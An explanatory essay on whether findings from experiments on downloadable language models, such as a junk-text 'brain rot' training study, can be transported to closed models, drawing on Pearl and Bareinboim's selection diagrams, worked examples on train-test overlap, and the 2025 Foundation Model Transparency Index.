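# Unequal access to AI training details and the judgement of which mechanisms differ between models

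## What must be known before a finding is carried from one model to another

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict and write text. Researchers outside the companies that build the leading models run many of their experiments on models they can download, then draw conclusions about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which they can reach only through the companies' products. These conclusions are sound if the two models are alike in the respects that matter to the experiment. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of causal transportability, set out in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), gives exact conditions for carrying a finding from one setting to another, and applying them requires knowing how the settings differ. The companies keep much of this information private, including the models' architecture, training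 data and course of training.

The source model is the one researchers experimented on, and the target model is the one an analyst draws a conclusion about. Transporting a result means combining it with what the analyst knows about the target to infer a causal effect in the target.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of low-quality training text in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued the training of four downloadable models, Meta's Llama3 8B Instruct and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, on posts from Twitter/X. Some copies of each model received junk, defined as posts of fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Other copies received posts of more than 100 tokens that had drawn no response. Each set had about 1.22 million tokens, and the training settings were the same, so that any difference in the results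 would come from the posts.

With Llama, the team also mixed the two sets in several proportions. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama correctly answered 72.1 per cent of the grade-school science questions in the ARC-Challenge test after training on the control posts alone, and 57.2 per cent after training on junk alone. Its risk score on AdvBench, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, rose from 68 to 88.8 out of 100. When the team instead defined junk by writing quality, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the science score fell less, from 76.6 to 67.7 per cent.

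The team limited these findings to Twitter/X junk and "the models studied", though they also recommended regular "cognitive health checks" for models in use. Fortune (2025) noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. A year later, a statement from one of the universities involved, Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), announced that the Conference on Language Modeling had accepted the study and described the finding as one about "AI models". An article headlined *AI like ChatGPT can get "brain rot" by scrolling the internet* extended the finding to ChatGPT, a closed model, while acknowledging that nobody had tested it. Tom's Guide's *AI becomes dumber when trained on viral internet content*, however, judged brain rot in ChatGPT unlikely because the makers of the largest models choose their training material carefully. Settling the matter would require knowing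 how OpenAI trains its models, but Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that outsiders know very little about the design and training of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

### How a language model is made

A developer first chooses the model's architecture, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic the text passes through, how wide each layer is, and how the program relates each token to the others around it. Training then sets the weights, a very large number of parameters whose values the architecture does not specify.

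In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model, much of it from the web. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The most common form is instruction tuning, which uses pairs of a request and a good response. Many developers of downloadable models release both the pretrained and the fine-tuned versions, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of what models know about population statistics, compares the two.

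In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than imitating examples, and a person, a second model or an automatic check scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer chooses what to reward, and that choice can affect how long a model reasons before it answers or which requests it refuses. The training recipe consists of the data mixture, the stages and their order, the objectives, the rewards and the numerical settings.

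Xing and colleagues took models that had already been through pretraining and instruction tuning, trained them further on next-token prediction on tweets (continual pretraining), and then repeated the instruction tuning with 5,000 examples. When they raised that number to 50,000, Llama recovered only partly and stayed 17.3 percentage points below its baseline on the science questions. A company that trained on the same tweets would probably include them much earlier, among trillions of other tokens, and follow them with far more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether the damage would persist depends on how the company trains its model.

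### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through the developer's product or interface. Michaelov and colleagues describe it as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. The procedure may include a system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's words), filters, web search, or more than one language model. So when a closed model refuses a request, an observer cannot tell whether the refusal came from the weights or a filter. The developer can also change the system without changing its name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

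An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Michaelov and colleagues also require the developer to supply the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model. A researcher can then keep a copy that does not change, look inside it, and train it further, as the junk-text experiment required.

Releasing a model's weights does not disclose how the model was trained. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tests open-weight models on medical conclusions and warns that the models may have met the test items in training, because their developers have not published the date at which the training data end. The developer of a fully open model supplies this missing information by publishing the training data, code and recipe along with the weights. Michaelov and colleagues consider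 open weights enough for measuring and comparing what models do, but only sometimes enough for research into a model's inner workings, for which the researcher may also need the data or the training code.

Someone who experiments on Llama and draws a conclusion about ChatGPT knows which model they tested but little about the model their conclusion describes. If Llama's training data and recipe are also unpublished, some of the details needed to compare the two models are missing for both.

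### Mechanisms and interventions

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build their theory on structural causal models. Such a model has four parts: background variables U, which stand for everything the analyst leaves unexplained; observed variables V; a function for each observed variable, which fixes its value from its causes; and a probability distribution P(u) over the background. Their simplest example has three functions:

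z = f_Z(u_Z)

x = f_X(z, u_X)

y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

Each function is a mechanism, the process by which a variable's causes determine its value. In the junk-text case, let z be a developer's policy on web data, x the share of junk in the training text, and y a model's score on a test. Leaving z out of the third line means assuming that the data policy affects the score only through the share of junk. This is an empirical assumption and quite possibly false, because a developer who is careless about junk may also be careless about other things that affect the score.

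An intervention replaces one mechanism in a causal model and leaves the others alone. The operator do(x₀) replaces the equation that determines x with x = x₀, and P(y | do(x₀)) is the distribution of the outcome y in the altered model. Xing and colleagues intervened in this way when they set the share of junk in Llama's training data to 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. If they had instead compared existing models with more and less junk in their data, every other difference between the developers would also have affected the result.

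### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim introduce transport with two cities. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y for every age group Z. They want to know the effect in New York, where nobody has run a trial and the residents are on average older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can keep the age-specific results from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New York:

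P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target, New York, and the sum runs over the age groups. The first factor comes from the trial and the second from population figures. Together they describe the result of an experiment that nobody has run. This kind of expression is called a transport formula. Demographers have reweighted figures this way for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim ask what justifies treating the age-specific effects as the same in both places.

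A trial that recorded language proficiency instead of age shows why the question is needed. In this example, proficiency influences neither the treatment nor the outcome. It is only correlated with age, which neither city's data include. Proficiency differs between New York and Los Angeles. The two cities may have the same age distribution, with New Yorkers acquiring the skill at a younger age, in which case the difference is irrelevant and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. Or age and skill may be related in the same way in both cities and New Yorkers may be older, in which case the effect in New York may well be different.

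Suppose half of the people in Los Angeles are young and half are old. Under treatment, 80 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of the old recover, or 60 per cent overall. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the young and 80 per cent of the old are proficient. The researchers have no data on age. They observe that 53 per cent of proficient people and 70 per cent of the others recover under treatment, and that 60 per cent of people in Los Angeles and 70 per cent in New York are proficient.

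| Reason for New York's higher proficiency | Correct use of the Los Angeles result | Recovery under treatment in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Same ages, but more of the young (60 per cent) are proficient | Carry it over unchanged | 60 per cent |
| Three quarters of the city is old; age and skill are related as in Los Angeles | Reweight by age, which nobody recorded | 50 per cent |
| More people are proficient, and proficiency itself governs the response | Reweight by proficiency | 58 per cent |

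All three rows fit the researchers' figures, and a larger trial would not help them choose among the rows. In the last row, language skill plays the part that age played in the original example. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the age account can generate every distribution of X, Y and Z that the language-skill account can, yet the two accounts require different formulas for transporting the result. To transport it, researchers have to know which mechanism produced the difference between the cities.

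A variable that the treatment itself alters needs yet another treatment. The example in Pearl and Bareinboim is a biological marker Z that lies between a drug X and a disease Y. If the cities differ only in how the marker responds to the drug, and no hidden factor affects both drug and marker, the weights have to be the marker levels that go with each level of the drug in the target:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

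In the junk-text study, skipped reasoning is plausibly a variable of this sort. Llama gave no reasoning before its answer in 84 per cent of its failures after junk training. If skipping the reasoning is how junk text leads to wrong answers, one needs to know how often a closed model would skip it at each level of junk before applying the result to that model. Only the model's developer could train the versions needed to measure this.

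### Selection diagrams

To keep track of such differences Pearl and Bareinboim draw them into the causal graph. Their Definition 4 starts from a pair of structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target, which share a causal diagram G, that is, the same variables joined by the same arrows. The selection diagram D is built from G by two rules:

1. Every arrow in G is also an arrow in D.
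2. D contains an extra arrow S_i → V_i whenever there might exist a discrepancy between the mechanisms f_i and f_i*, or between the background distributions P(U_i) and P*(U_i).

The added S variables are the selection nodes. Because of the word "might", suspecting that a mechanism differs is enough reason to add a node, while omitting the node asserts that the mechanism is the same in both places. The diagram for the age example has one selection node, which points at age. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, explain that this means the cities differ only in the factors that determine their age distributions, and that the age-specific effects are the same in both. The reweighting is justified because there is no selection node at the outcome. More generally, the first transport formula is valid when the treatment does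 not affect the variables in Z and, once the experimenter sets X, those variables block every path from a selection node to the outcome. An analyst with no grounds for omitting any node has to put one at every variable, and then nothing about the target can be inferred from the source experiment.

A difference between models can be ignored if its node points only at X, because the experimenter sets X and so removes whatever normally determines it. In the disagreement about ChatGPT, the argument in Tom's Guide that the makers of the largest models choose their data carefully concerns what determines the share of junk. If it is right, ChatGPT is unlikely to be fed much junk, but that is no reason to think junk would damage ChatGPT less than it damaged Llama. The damage depends on the mechanisms between the junk and the test score: the model's size and architecture, the rest of its data, and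 its later training.

A target may also have a stage of training that the source lacks, such as a long course of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The shared diagram in Definition 4 can still represent this difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) show how a selection node can switch an arrow on in one setting and off in the other. The analyst still has to know, or suspect, that the stage exists and where in the diagram it acts.

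Pearl and Bareinboim assume that scientific knowledge about which mechanisms are invariant is already available. They concede that this knowledge is more demanding than what is needed to draw the causal graph of a single population, but call it "a prerequisite for any attempt to justify transfer of findings across populations". In their conclusions they soften the requirement slightly, saying that the analyst needs to know "at least qualitatively" where two populations may differ, and that any serious causal study of observational data already relies on similar judgements. Their conditions also describe a worst case, in which any variable might change the size of the effect. An analyst willing to assume that the effects of certain causes add up can transport more findings.

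These concessions help a physician more than a researcher who studies language models. The age distribution of New York's population is public, and much medical research examines whether older people respond differently to a drug. The developer of a commercial model holds the corresponding facts about it and, as Michaelov and colleagues note, has competitive reasons to withhold them.

### What takes the place of a population

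In the city example, the probabilities are proportions of people. Llama3 8B Instruct has only one released version, so it is less obvious what P(y | do(x)) is a proportion of. The theory needs only a distribution over the background factors U, which doesn't have to come from a population of people. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), for example, mention a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to act in a new environment. For a language model, the background factors include the random choices in a training run (the starting weights, the order of the data), the prompts, the test items and the randomness in each answer.

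Studies differ in what their figures average over. The 57.2 per cent for junk-trained Llama is an average over the questions in ARC-Challenge, so it describes how one set of weights does on one set of questions. A claim about how junk training affects Llama in general would also have to average over training runs, since the same recipe with a different random start gives different weights.

When two populations of prompts differ in a measurable way, the first transport formula applies to them as it does to populations that differ in age. Xing and colleagues gave Llama the ARC-Challenge questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Training on junk data lowered its score by 14.9 points with the instruction and 4.6 points without it. If users of one product ask for step-by-step reasoning in a fifth of their questions and users of another in four fifths, the formula gives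 an average loss of 6.7 points for the first group and 12.8 for the second, provided their questions are like those in the test.

This calculation assumes that both sets of users are using the same Llama model. If the second product runs on a different model, the figures of 14.9 and 4.6 must also hold for that model. Reweighting prompts cannot establish this, because it depends on how the other model turns its training into answers. A selection node at the test score represents this uncertainty.

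Xing and colleagues also averaged the effect of junk over all four models. They divided the difference between junk and control by the variation due to the choice of model, a statistic known as Hedges' g, which exceeded 0.3 for reasoning and for handling long texts. They report that the effect also appeared in larger models, with gentler training settings and without the final instruction tuning. These results are some evidence that the mechanism is widely shared, and they make a similar effect in a closed model more plausible than Llama's result alone would. But the team chose the four models to differ in family, size and generation, and all four can be downloaded. They are not a random sample from a population that includes ChatGPT or Claude, so applying the average to those models still requires a reason to think that the same mechanisms produce the effect in them.

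## How not knowing the training recipe weakens the inference

Many conclusions about a closed model need no transport, because outsiders can test them on the model itself. Anyone with an account can measure how often ChatGPT answers a set of science questions correctly. They can also run experiments, such as adding an instruction to reason step by step to a random half of the questions. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect trivially transportable when an analyst can work it out from data on the target alone (their Definition 6). The analyst then needs neither the training recipe nor any knowledge of other models. The result describes the system as the company served it that day, on prompts like those in the test.

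The recipe starts to matter when researchers cannot run the experiment through the model's interface. They cannot test most claims about a model's internal workings this way. To show that a pattern of activity inside the network causes refusals, for example, a researcher needs the weights in order to alter that activity and observe what the model then does. Claims about training have the same problem, since no outsider can add junk posts to ChatGPT's pretraining data. If a company sells fine-tuning as a service, outsiders can run some training experiments, but only on the finished model and with the methods the company offers. Unreleased models are harder still to study because outsiders have no data on them. Once the company releases a model, anyone can test claims about its behaviour, but claims about its training and internal workings still need transport from other models.

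A single sentence can combine a claim that relies on transporting a finding from other models with one that doesn't. "Junk text has made ChatGPT worse at reasoning" implies that ChatGPT's scores have fallen, which anyone can check by measuring them over time. It also names junk text as the cause, and that part needs transport. A falling score could result from junk text, but also from a cheaper model, a new filter or a change in the reward.

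### Two diagrams for the same pair of models

Definition 4 requires a selection node wherever a difference "might exist", so the diagram depends on what the analyst knows. This is an interpretation, since Pearl and Bareinboim do not discuss two analysts with different information, but their explanation supports it. They write that a node on every variable means "we have no reason to believe that the populations share any mechanism in common".

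On this reading, a developer's employee and an outside researcher who compare the same two models should draw different diagrams, and both diagrams can be correct. Suppose both models learned to follow instructions from the same set of examples, and only the developers know this. The employee omits the node for that stage, but the researcher has to include it because they can't rule out a difference. Where the models do differ, both people draw the node, but the employee also knows what the difference is and can often measure it.

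The outsider's extra nodes can never make transport easier. Every pair of causal models that fits the insider's diagram also fits the outsider's, so any formula valid for the outsider is also valid for the insider. The insider's formula may not be valid for the outsider, because it may rely on a mechanism being the same in both models when the outsider cannot rule out a difference.

An outsider might overlook a possible difference between the models, such as a training stage unknown outside the company, and so draw a simpler diagram. The algebra will then produce a formula that may be wrong.

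### An example with test questions in the training data

Suppose researchers want to know how a training method X affects a model's score on a test. Z records whether a question was in the model's pretraining data, and Y whether the model answers it correctly. X is a stage that comes after pretraining and adds no test questions, so it has no effect on Z. The researchers run the experiment on a source model and find the following (all the figures are invented):

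| | Accuracy without X | Accuracy with X |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the training data (seen) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Other questions (unseen) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the source, 80 per cent of the questions are seen. Its overall score is therefore 0.70 without the method and 0.82 with it:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The target is a closed model that has not had X. The researchers want to know what it would score if its developer used the method. Only 40 per cent of the questions are in its training data. If the method produces the same accuracy on seen and unseen questions as it did in the source, the transport formula for the two cities applies, with train-test overlap in place of age:

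0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

An insider who knows the 40 per cent figure can do this calculation. An outsider can say only that the overlap is somewhere between none and all of the questions, so the score would be between 0.5 and 0.9. Reporting the source's 0.82 as the target's likely score assumes that the target's overlap is also 80 per cent.

The formula is valid only if X does not affect Z. If the method involved training on newly collected web pages, it might add test questions that the model had not been trained on before, in which case even the insider's 40 per cent would be the wrong weight.

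So far both analysts have assumed that accuracy within each group is the same in the two models. Now suppose that it may differ by up to 0.1 in either direction, for example because the target is larger or was fine-tuned differently. The insider's range then runs from 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 to 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The outsider's range widens to 0.4 to 1.0.

The outsider does not know the target's overlap or where the two models differ. The outsider does know how to use the overlap in the formula, and the developer could supply that figure without publishing any training data. But the outsider also does not know whether the models differ in how training turns into correct answers. If they do, the formula is wrong, and publishing the overlap narrows the range from 0.4–1.0 to 0.56–0.76 without correcting the formula. Statisticians recognised the need to understand such differences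 long before selection diagrams existed. Bareinboim (2014), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, cites a 1958 textbook by David Cox, according to which extrapolation between differing studies requires "some understanding of the reasons for the differences".

Outsiders can sometimes work out the missing quantity. Suppose they test the closed model without X and it scores 0.50. If its accuracy without X is 0.8 on seen questions and 0.3 on unseen ones, as in the source, the overlap must be 40 per cent. They can then put 40 per cent into the formula and get 0.66, the same answer as the insider.

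This works only if the accuracies within each group are the same. If each may be off by 0.1, a score of 0.50 is compatible with any overlap from 20 to 60 per cent. A low score might mean that the model has seen few of the questions, or that it has seen many and is worse at answering them. With this uncertainty, the predicted score after X lies between 0.48 and 0.84.

| What the analyst knows about the target | Predicted score if accuracy within groups is the same | Predicted score if it may differ by up to 0.1 |
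|---|---|---|
| The overlap (insider) | 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Only its score without X (outsider who has tested it) | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Nothing (outsider who has not tested it, or cannot) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The bottom row is the position of an outsider who wants to draw a conclusion about an unreleased model.

### When no formula exists

To prove that an effect is not transportable, one constructs two causal models that agree on all the available data and disagree on the answer. In the example, the outsider's data consist of the source experiment and the target's score of 0.50. Both fit the account already given, with an overlap of 40 per cent and a score of 0.66 after X. They also fit an account in which the overlap is 80 per cent, as in the source, but the target answers only 0.6 of the seen questions and 0.1 of the unseen ones correctly:

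0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

Suppose also that the developer has already used another method with the same effect as X, so X would add nothing and the score after X would be 0.50. No analysis would let the outsider favour one account over the other, because the data are the same under both.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* makes this a general test (Lemma 2) and applies it to the smallest diagram in which transport fails. The diagram contains X, Y, a hidden factor U that influences both, and a selection node at Y. X might be a training method and U the developer's resources, which affect both whether the developer uses the method and how well its models perform. Each variable is 0 or 1. A fair coin determines U, and X equals U unless someone intervenes. In the source, Y is 1 whenever X and U differ.

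The target could be either of two candidates. In the first, Y is 1 whenever X and U are equal, and in the second, Y is always 1. People who only observe the target always find X equal to U, so they see Y = 1 every time under either candidate. If someone sets X to 1, U is still the result of a coin toss, so Y is 1 half of the time under the first candidate and always under the second. The two candidates agree on everything observable in the target and on every experiment in the source, so no formula can produce the effect in the target from those data.

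Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm, sID, which takes a selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or reports failure. It splits the effect into smaller parts and works out each one directly from the source experiments where possible. If a selection node prevents this, it tries to use observations of the target instead. They prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it fails, a pair of disagreeing models exists and every other method would fail too. Failure always comes from a structure they call an s-hedge, a group of variables that includes X, in which hidden common causes link the variables and a selection node points at one of them. The group contains a smaller group of the same kind that excludes X and leads to the outcome. The selection node need not point at the outcome, so a difference at an intermediate step can be enough to prevent transport.

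An outsider whose diagram contains an s-hedge therefore gains nothing from a better statistical method or a larger experiment on the same source. They have to learn that some mechanism is the same in both models, measure something new, or assume something about the form of the functions.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that in the limiting case, where every variable has a selection node, transport becomes the ordinary problem of identifying an effect from the target's own data. This is sometimes possible, as in their Example 4. Nothing hidden influences both X and Y there, so an analyst can compare people in the target who took the treatment with people who did not.

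A city contains both people who received X and people who did not, but a closed model was trained either with X or without it, so there is usually no comparison to make. Successive releases from one company provide some variation, but a new release may have a different architecture, more data and a larger budget as well as the new method. These other changes would act as hidden common causes, as U does in the proof. With a node at every variable, an outsider therefore can't in practice draw any conclusion about the effects of training.

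### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When no formula exists, an analyst can calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest answers compatible with the data and some weaker assumption. The right-hand column of the table above gives such bounds, assuming that accuracy within each group differs by no more than 0.1. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the assumption to find where the conclusion changes.

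Suppose the question is only whether X would help the target, which now scores 0.50. The insider's range of 0.56 to 0.76 lies entirely above that score, so the insider can conclude that it would. The outsider's range of 0.48 to 0.84 includes a slight loss, so the outsider cannot. More generally, if accuracy may differ by up to d, the lowest score the insider must allow for is 0.66 − d, and the lowest for the outsider who has tested the model is 0.66 − 1.8d. The outsider's lowest score falls faster because uncertainty about accuracy also affects the estimate of the overlap. The insider can therefore conclude that X would help as long as d is below 0.16, while the outsider can do so only if d is below about 0.09.

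Not knowing the overlap would not have this consequence by itself. In the source, X adds 0.1 on seen questions and 0.2 on unseen ones. If the same gains hold in the target, X adds between 0.1 and 0.2 there, whatever the overlap is. An outsider who knows that the gains hold can say that X helps, but not exactly how much. Many disputes about closed models are about the direction of an effect, and for these a wide range may be enough.

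The hard part is choosing d. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial leaves out something that changes how patients respond. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, cite a sensitivity analysis by Nguyen and colleagues for cases where effects differ between populations even among people with the same measured characteristics, and bounds by Breskin and colleagues on how far the estimate for the target could then be wrong. An analyst using such methods still needs some idea of how large the differences might be. For language models, an outsider could measure how much accuracy within each group varies among models that anyone can download. This variation gives a reasonable value of d only if the closed model is not much more unusual than those models, and judging that requires some knowledge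 of how its developer made it.

### Huitfeldt's objection

In a 2019 blog post, *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt accepts that Pearl and Bareinboim's framework is mathematically valid but argues that its selection diagrams demand too much knowledge. An analyst who follows the framework carries over the outcomes of the people who received the treatment, and so has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between source and target. Doctors usually carry over the size of the effect, meaning a comparison between treated and untreated people. They then need to account only for the factors that change that size, which are normally far fewer.

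He imagines a trial in men which finds that homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. To extend the finding to women using a selection diagram, the scientists would have to know and measure every cause of heart disease that differs between the sexes, which seems absurd if the remedy does nothing.

His other example is a trial of Russian roulette. In Russia, 1 per cent of those who do not play die within the year, against 18 per cent of those who play once. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5 per cent die. To predict what would happen if all Norwegians played, one has to choose a way of expressing the effect:

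- The risk ratio (the risk of death is 18 times as high) predicts that 9 per cent would die.
- The odds ratio, which compares the odds of dying, predicts 9.8 per cent.
- The risk difference (17 percentage points more) predicts 17.5 per cent.
- The survival ratio (the chance of surviving is about five sixths as high) predicts 17.1 per cent.

Huitfeldt prefers the survival ratio because five sixths is the proportion of empty chambers in the revolver, and the revolver works the same way in both countries. The risk ratio of 18 doesn't correspond to anything in the game, and is high only because few Russians in the trial died of other causes.

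Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, set out when this reasoning is justified. Their example is penicillin, which triggers a severe allergic reaction in some patients. The survival ratio, here the chance of having no reaction with penicillin divided by the chance without it, equals the proportion of patients who lack the traits that make penicillin trigger a reaction. It is therefore the same in two groups if those traits are equally common in both, provided that penicillin never prevents a reaction that would otherwise have occurred (monotonicity) and that the traits are independent of a patient's other risks of a reaction. They call these strong assumptions, to be judged case by case from background knowledge.

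Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, replied with a version of the same game. In Los Angeles, 17.5 per cent of people who play die, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. In New York, where the game is forbidden, 5 per cent die. If the diagram contains only the game, death and a selection node at death, the Los Angeles result cannot be transported to New York. They think this is the right answer for an analyst who knows only what the diagram contains, because the two cities might differ in any respect that affects mortality.

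They then add what everyone knows about the game. A person dies if their health fails (H), or if they play (X) and a bullet is in the chamber (B):

Y = H or (X and B)

The selection node now points only at health. H and B are independent and the revolvers are the same in both cities, so the game kills the same proportion of those who would otherwise have lived. In Los Angeles this proportion is (0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99, or one sixth. In New York, 5 per cent would die in any case and the game would kill one sixth of the remaining 95 per cent, for a total of 20.8 per cent.

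Cinelli and Pearl also drop the assumption that the game never saves anyone. They assume only that the proportion who die if they play is the same in both cities, both among people who would have died without the game and among people who would have lived. Mortality in New York would then lie between 16.8 and 20.8 per cent. In cases like this one, the width of the range is the difference between the two cities' death rates without treatment, divided by the source's survival rate without treatment. The range is therefore narrow when the source and target have similar death rates without treatment.

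A second source trial can make the range unnecessary and test the assumption. If 10 per cent of non-players and 25 per cent of players die in Chicago, the two trials imply that the game saves nobody and kills one sixth of those who would otherwise have lived. If 5 per cent of Chicago's non-players died instead, the same calculation would give a negative probability, so the assumption would be false. Researchers who run one training experiment on several downloadable models could apply the same check. Failure would show that the effect does not carry over in this form even among their own models, but if the check succeeded, they would still have to assume that the closed model behaves like the others.

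Cinelli and Pearl tried the method on real trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, in Indonesia, 98.9 per cent of untreated children and 99.2 per cent of treated children survived the trial. In West Java, only 95.4 per cent of untreated children survived. Cinelli and Pearl assumed that the supplements kill nobody, and used this figure and the Aceh results to predict that 96.7 per cent of treated children in West Java would survive, with a 95 per cent interval from 95.6 to 97.5. The actual figure was 96.8, which is encouraging, though the interval is wider than the effect itself. They warn that the method fails where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect. A test for language models has a similar problem if the answer key is wrong for some questions. Those questions make up a larger proportion of a strong model's failures than of a weak one's, so the same training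 method would correct a smaller proportion of the strong model's failures.

Huitfeldt's objection is correct about selection diagrams as Definition 4 describes them. Such a diagram shows only which variables influence which others and where the populations may differ, which is not enough to derive the five sixths. Cinelli and Pearl reply that a structural causal model can include the missing knowledge as a constraint on one of its functions, and that the model also makes clear when the extrapolation would fail. Neither side thinks that an analyst can do without this knowledge. In Russian roulette it comes from looking at the revolver, and in the homeopathy example presumably from chemistry.

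Language model researchers seldom know as much about how a training method produces its effect. In the invented example, X raised the source's score from 0.70 to 0.82, and the target scores 0.50 without it. An outsider who applies the same size of effect to the target would predict 0.59 from the ratio of the scores, 0.62 from their difference, 0.66 from the odds ratio and 0.70 from the ratio of the failure rates, which is the counterpart of the survival ratio. If both models have the same accuracy on seen questions and the same accuracy on unseen ones, the correct answer is 0.66, which the odds ratio gives only by coincidence. The ratio of the failure rates gives too high a prediction because X corrects half of the failures on seen questions but only two sevenths of those on unseen ones, and the target has more unseen questions. To allow for this, the outsider needs to know the target's train-test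 overlap.

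## What developers publish and what they keep to themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found no published figures on train-test overlap from any of 13 companies. A few companies publish nearly everything the researchers asked for about other parts of the training recipe, while the best-known ones publish very little.

### How the Transparency Index works

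The Index covers foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Wan and colleagues drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company one point for every indicator on which it disclosed enough about its main model. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover the data, computing power and methods that go into a model, another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use.

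Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, the team compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then reply, and scores rose by 9.71 points on average. So some of what first looked like secrecy was information the team had missed or a company was willing to clarify.

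The index's final average for 2025 was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not strictly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025).

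The upstream indicators are the closest to the training recipe. Companies earned an average of 9.2 of these 34 points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. The table shows the percentage of available points that eight companies earned in the categories that matter most for transport. "Model information" includes size and architecture, and "data properties" covers the size and composition of the training data and whether outsiders can examine or recreate the data.

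| Company and model | Model information | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 75 | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 75 | 33 | 20 | 22 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 75 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

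These were the companies' main models in May 2025, and several developers have since replaced them. For newer models, the main public sources are the system cards and model cards that developers publish at release, which mostly cover test results and safety, and the training data summaries that European Union law requires.

### Architecture, size and lineage

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the process in two short paragraphs, which don't give the number of weights or describe the architecture. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data.

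Outsiders can at least learn from that reference that Google built one model on the other. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) adds that every later model in the Gemini 3 Pro family derives from Gemini 3 Pro, which was not itself built on an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) names Gemini 3.6 Flash as the parent model and attributes the new version to "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". Someone who wants to transport a finding from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash therefore has some reason to think that the two share their pretraining. They also know that something about the reasoning differs, but the phrase is too vague to show where the selection node belongs.

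Anthropic has made a much more useful statement of this kind, that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners, while Fable 5 is on general release with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An analyst comparing the two can omit the selection nodes for architecture, data and training, even though Anthropic has disclosed hardly anything about them, because only the safeguards can make the two systems behave differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement.

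What a developer publishes about a model's lineage can also be a reason not to apply findings about one model to another. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Researchers therefore can't apply a finding about GPT-5.6 to Astra on the grounds that the two share a base.

All of these statements compare models from the same company. A full comparison of Llama with another company's closed model would need information from both developers.

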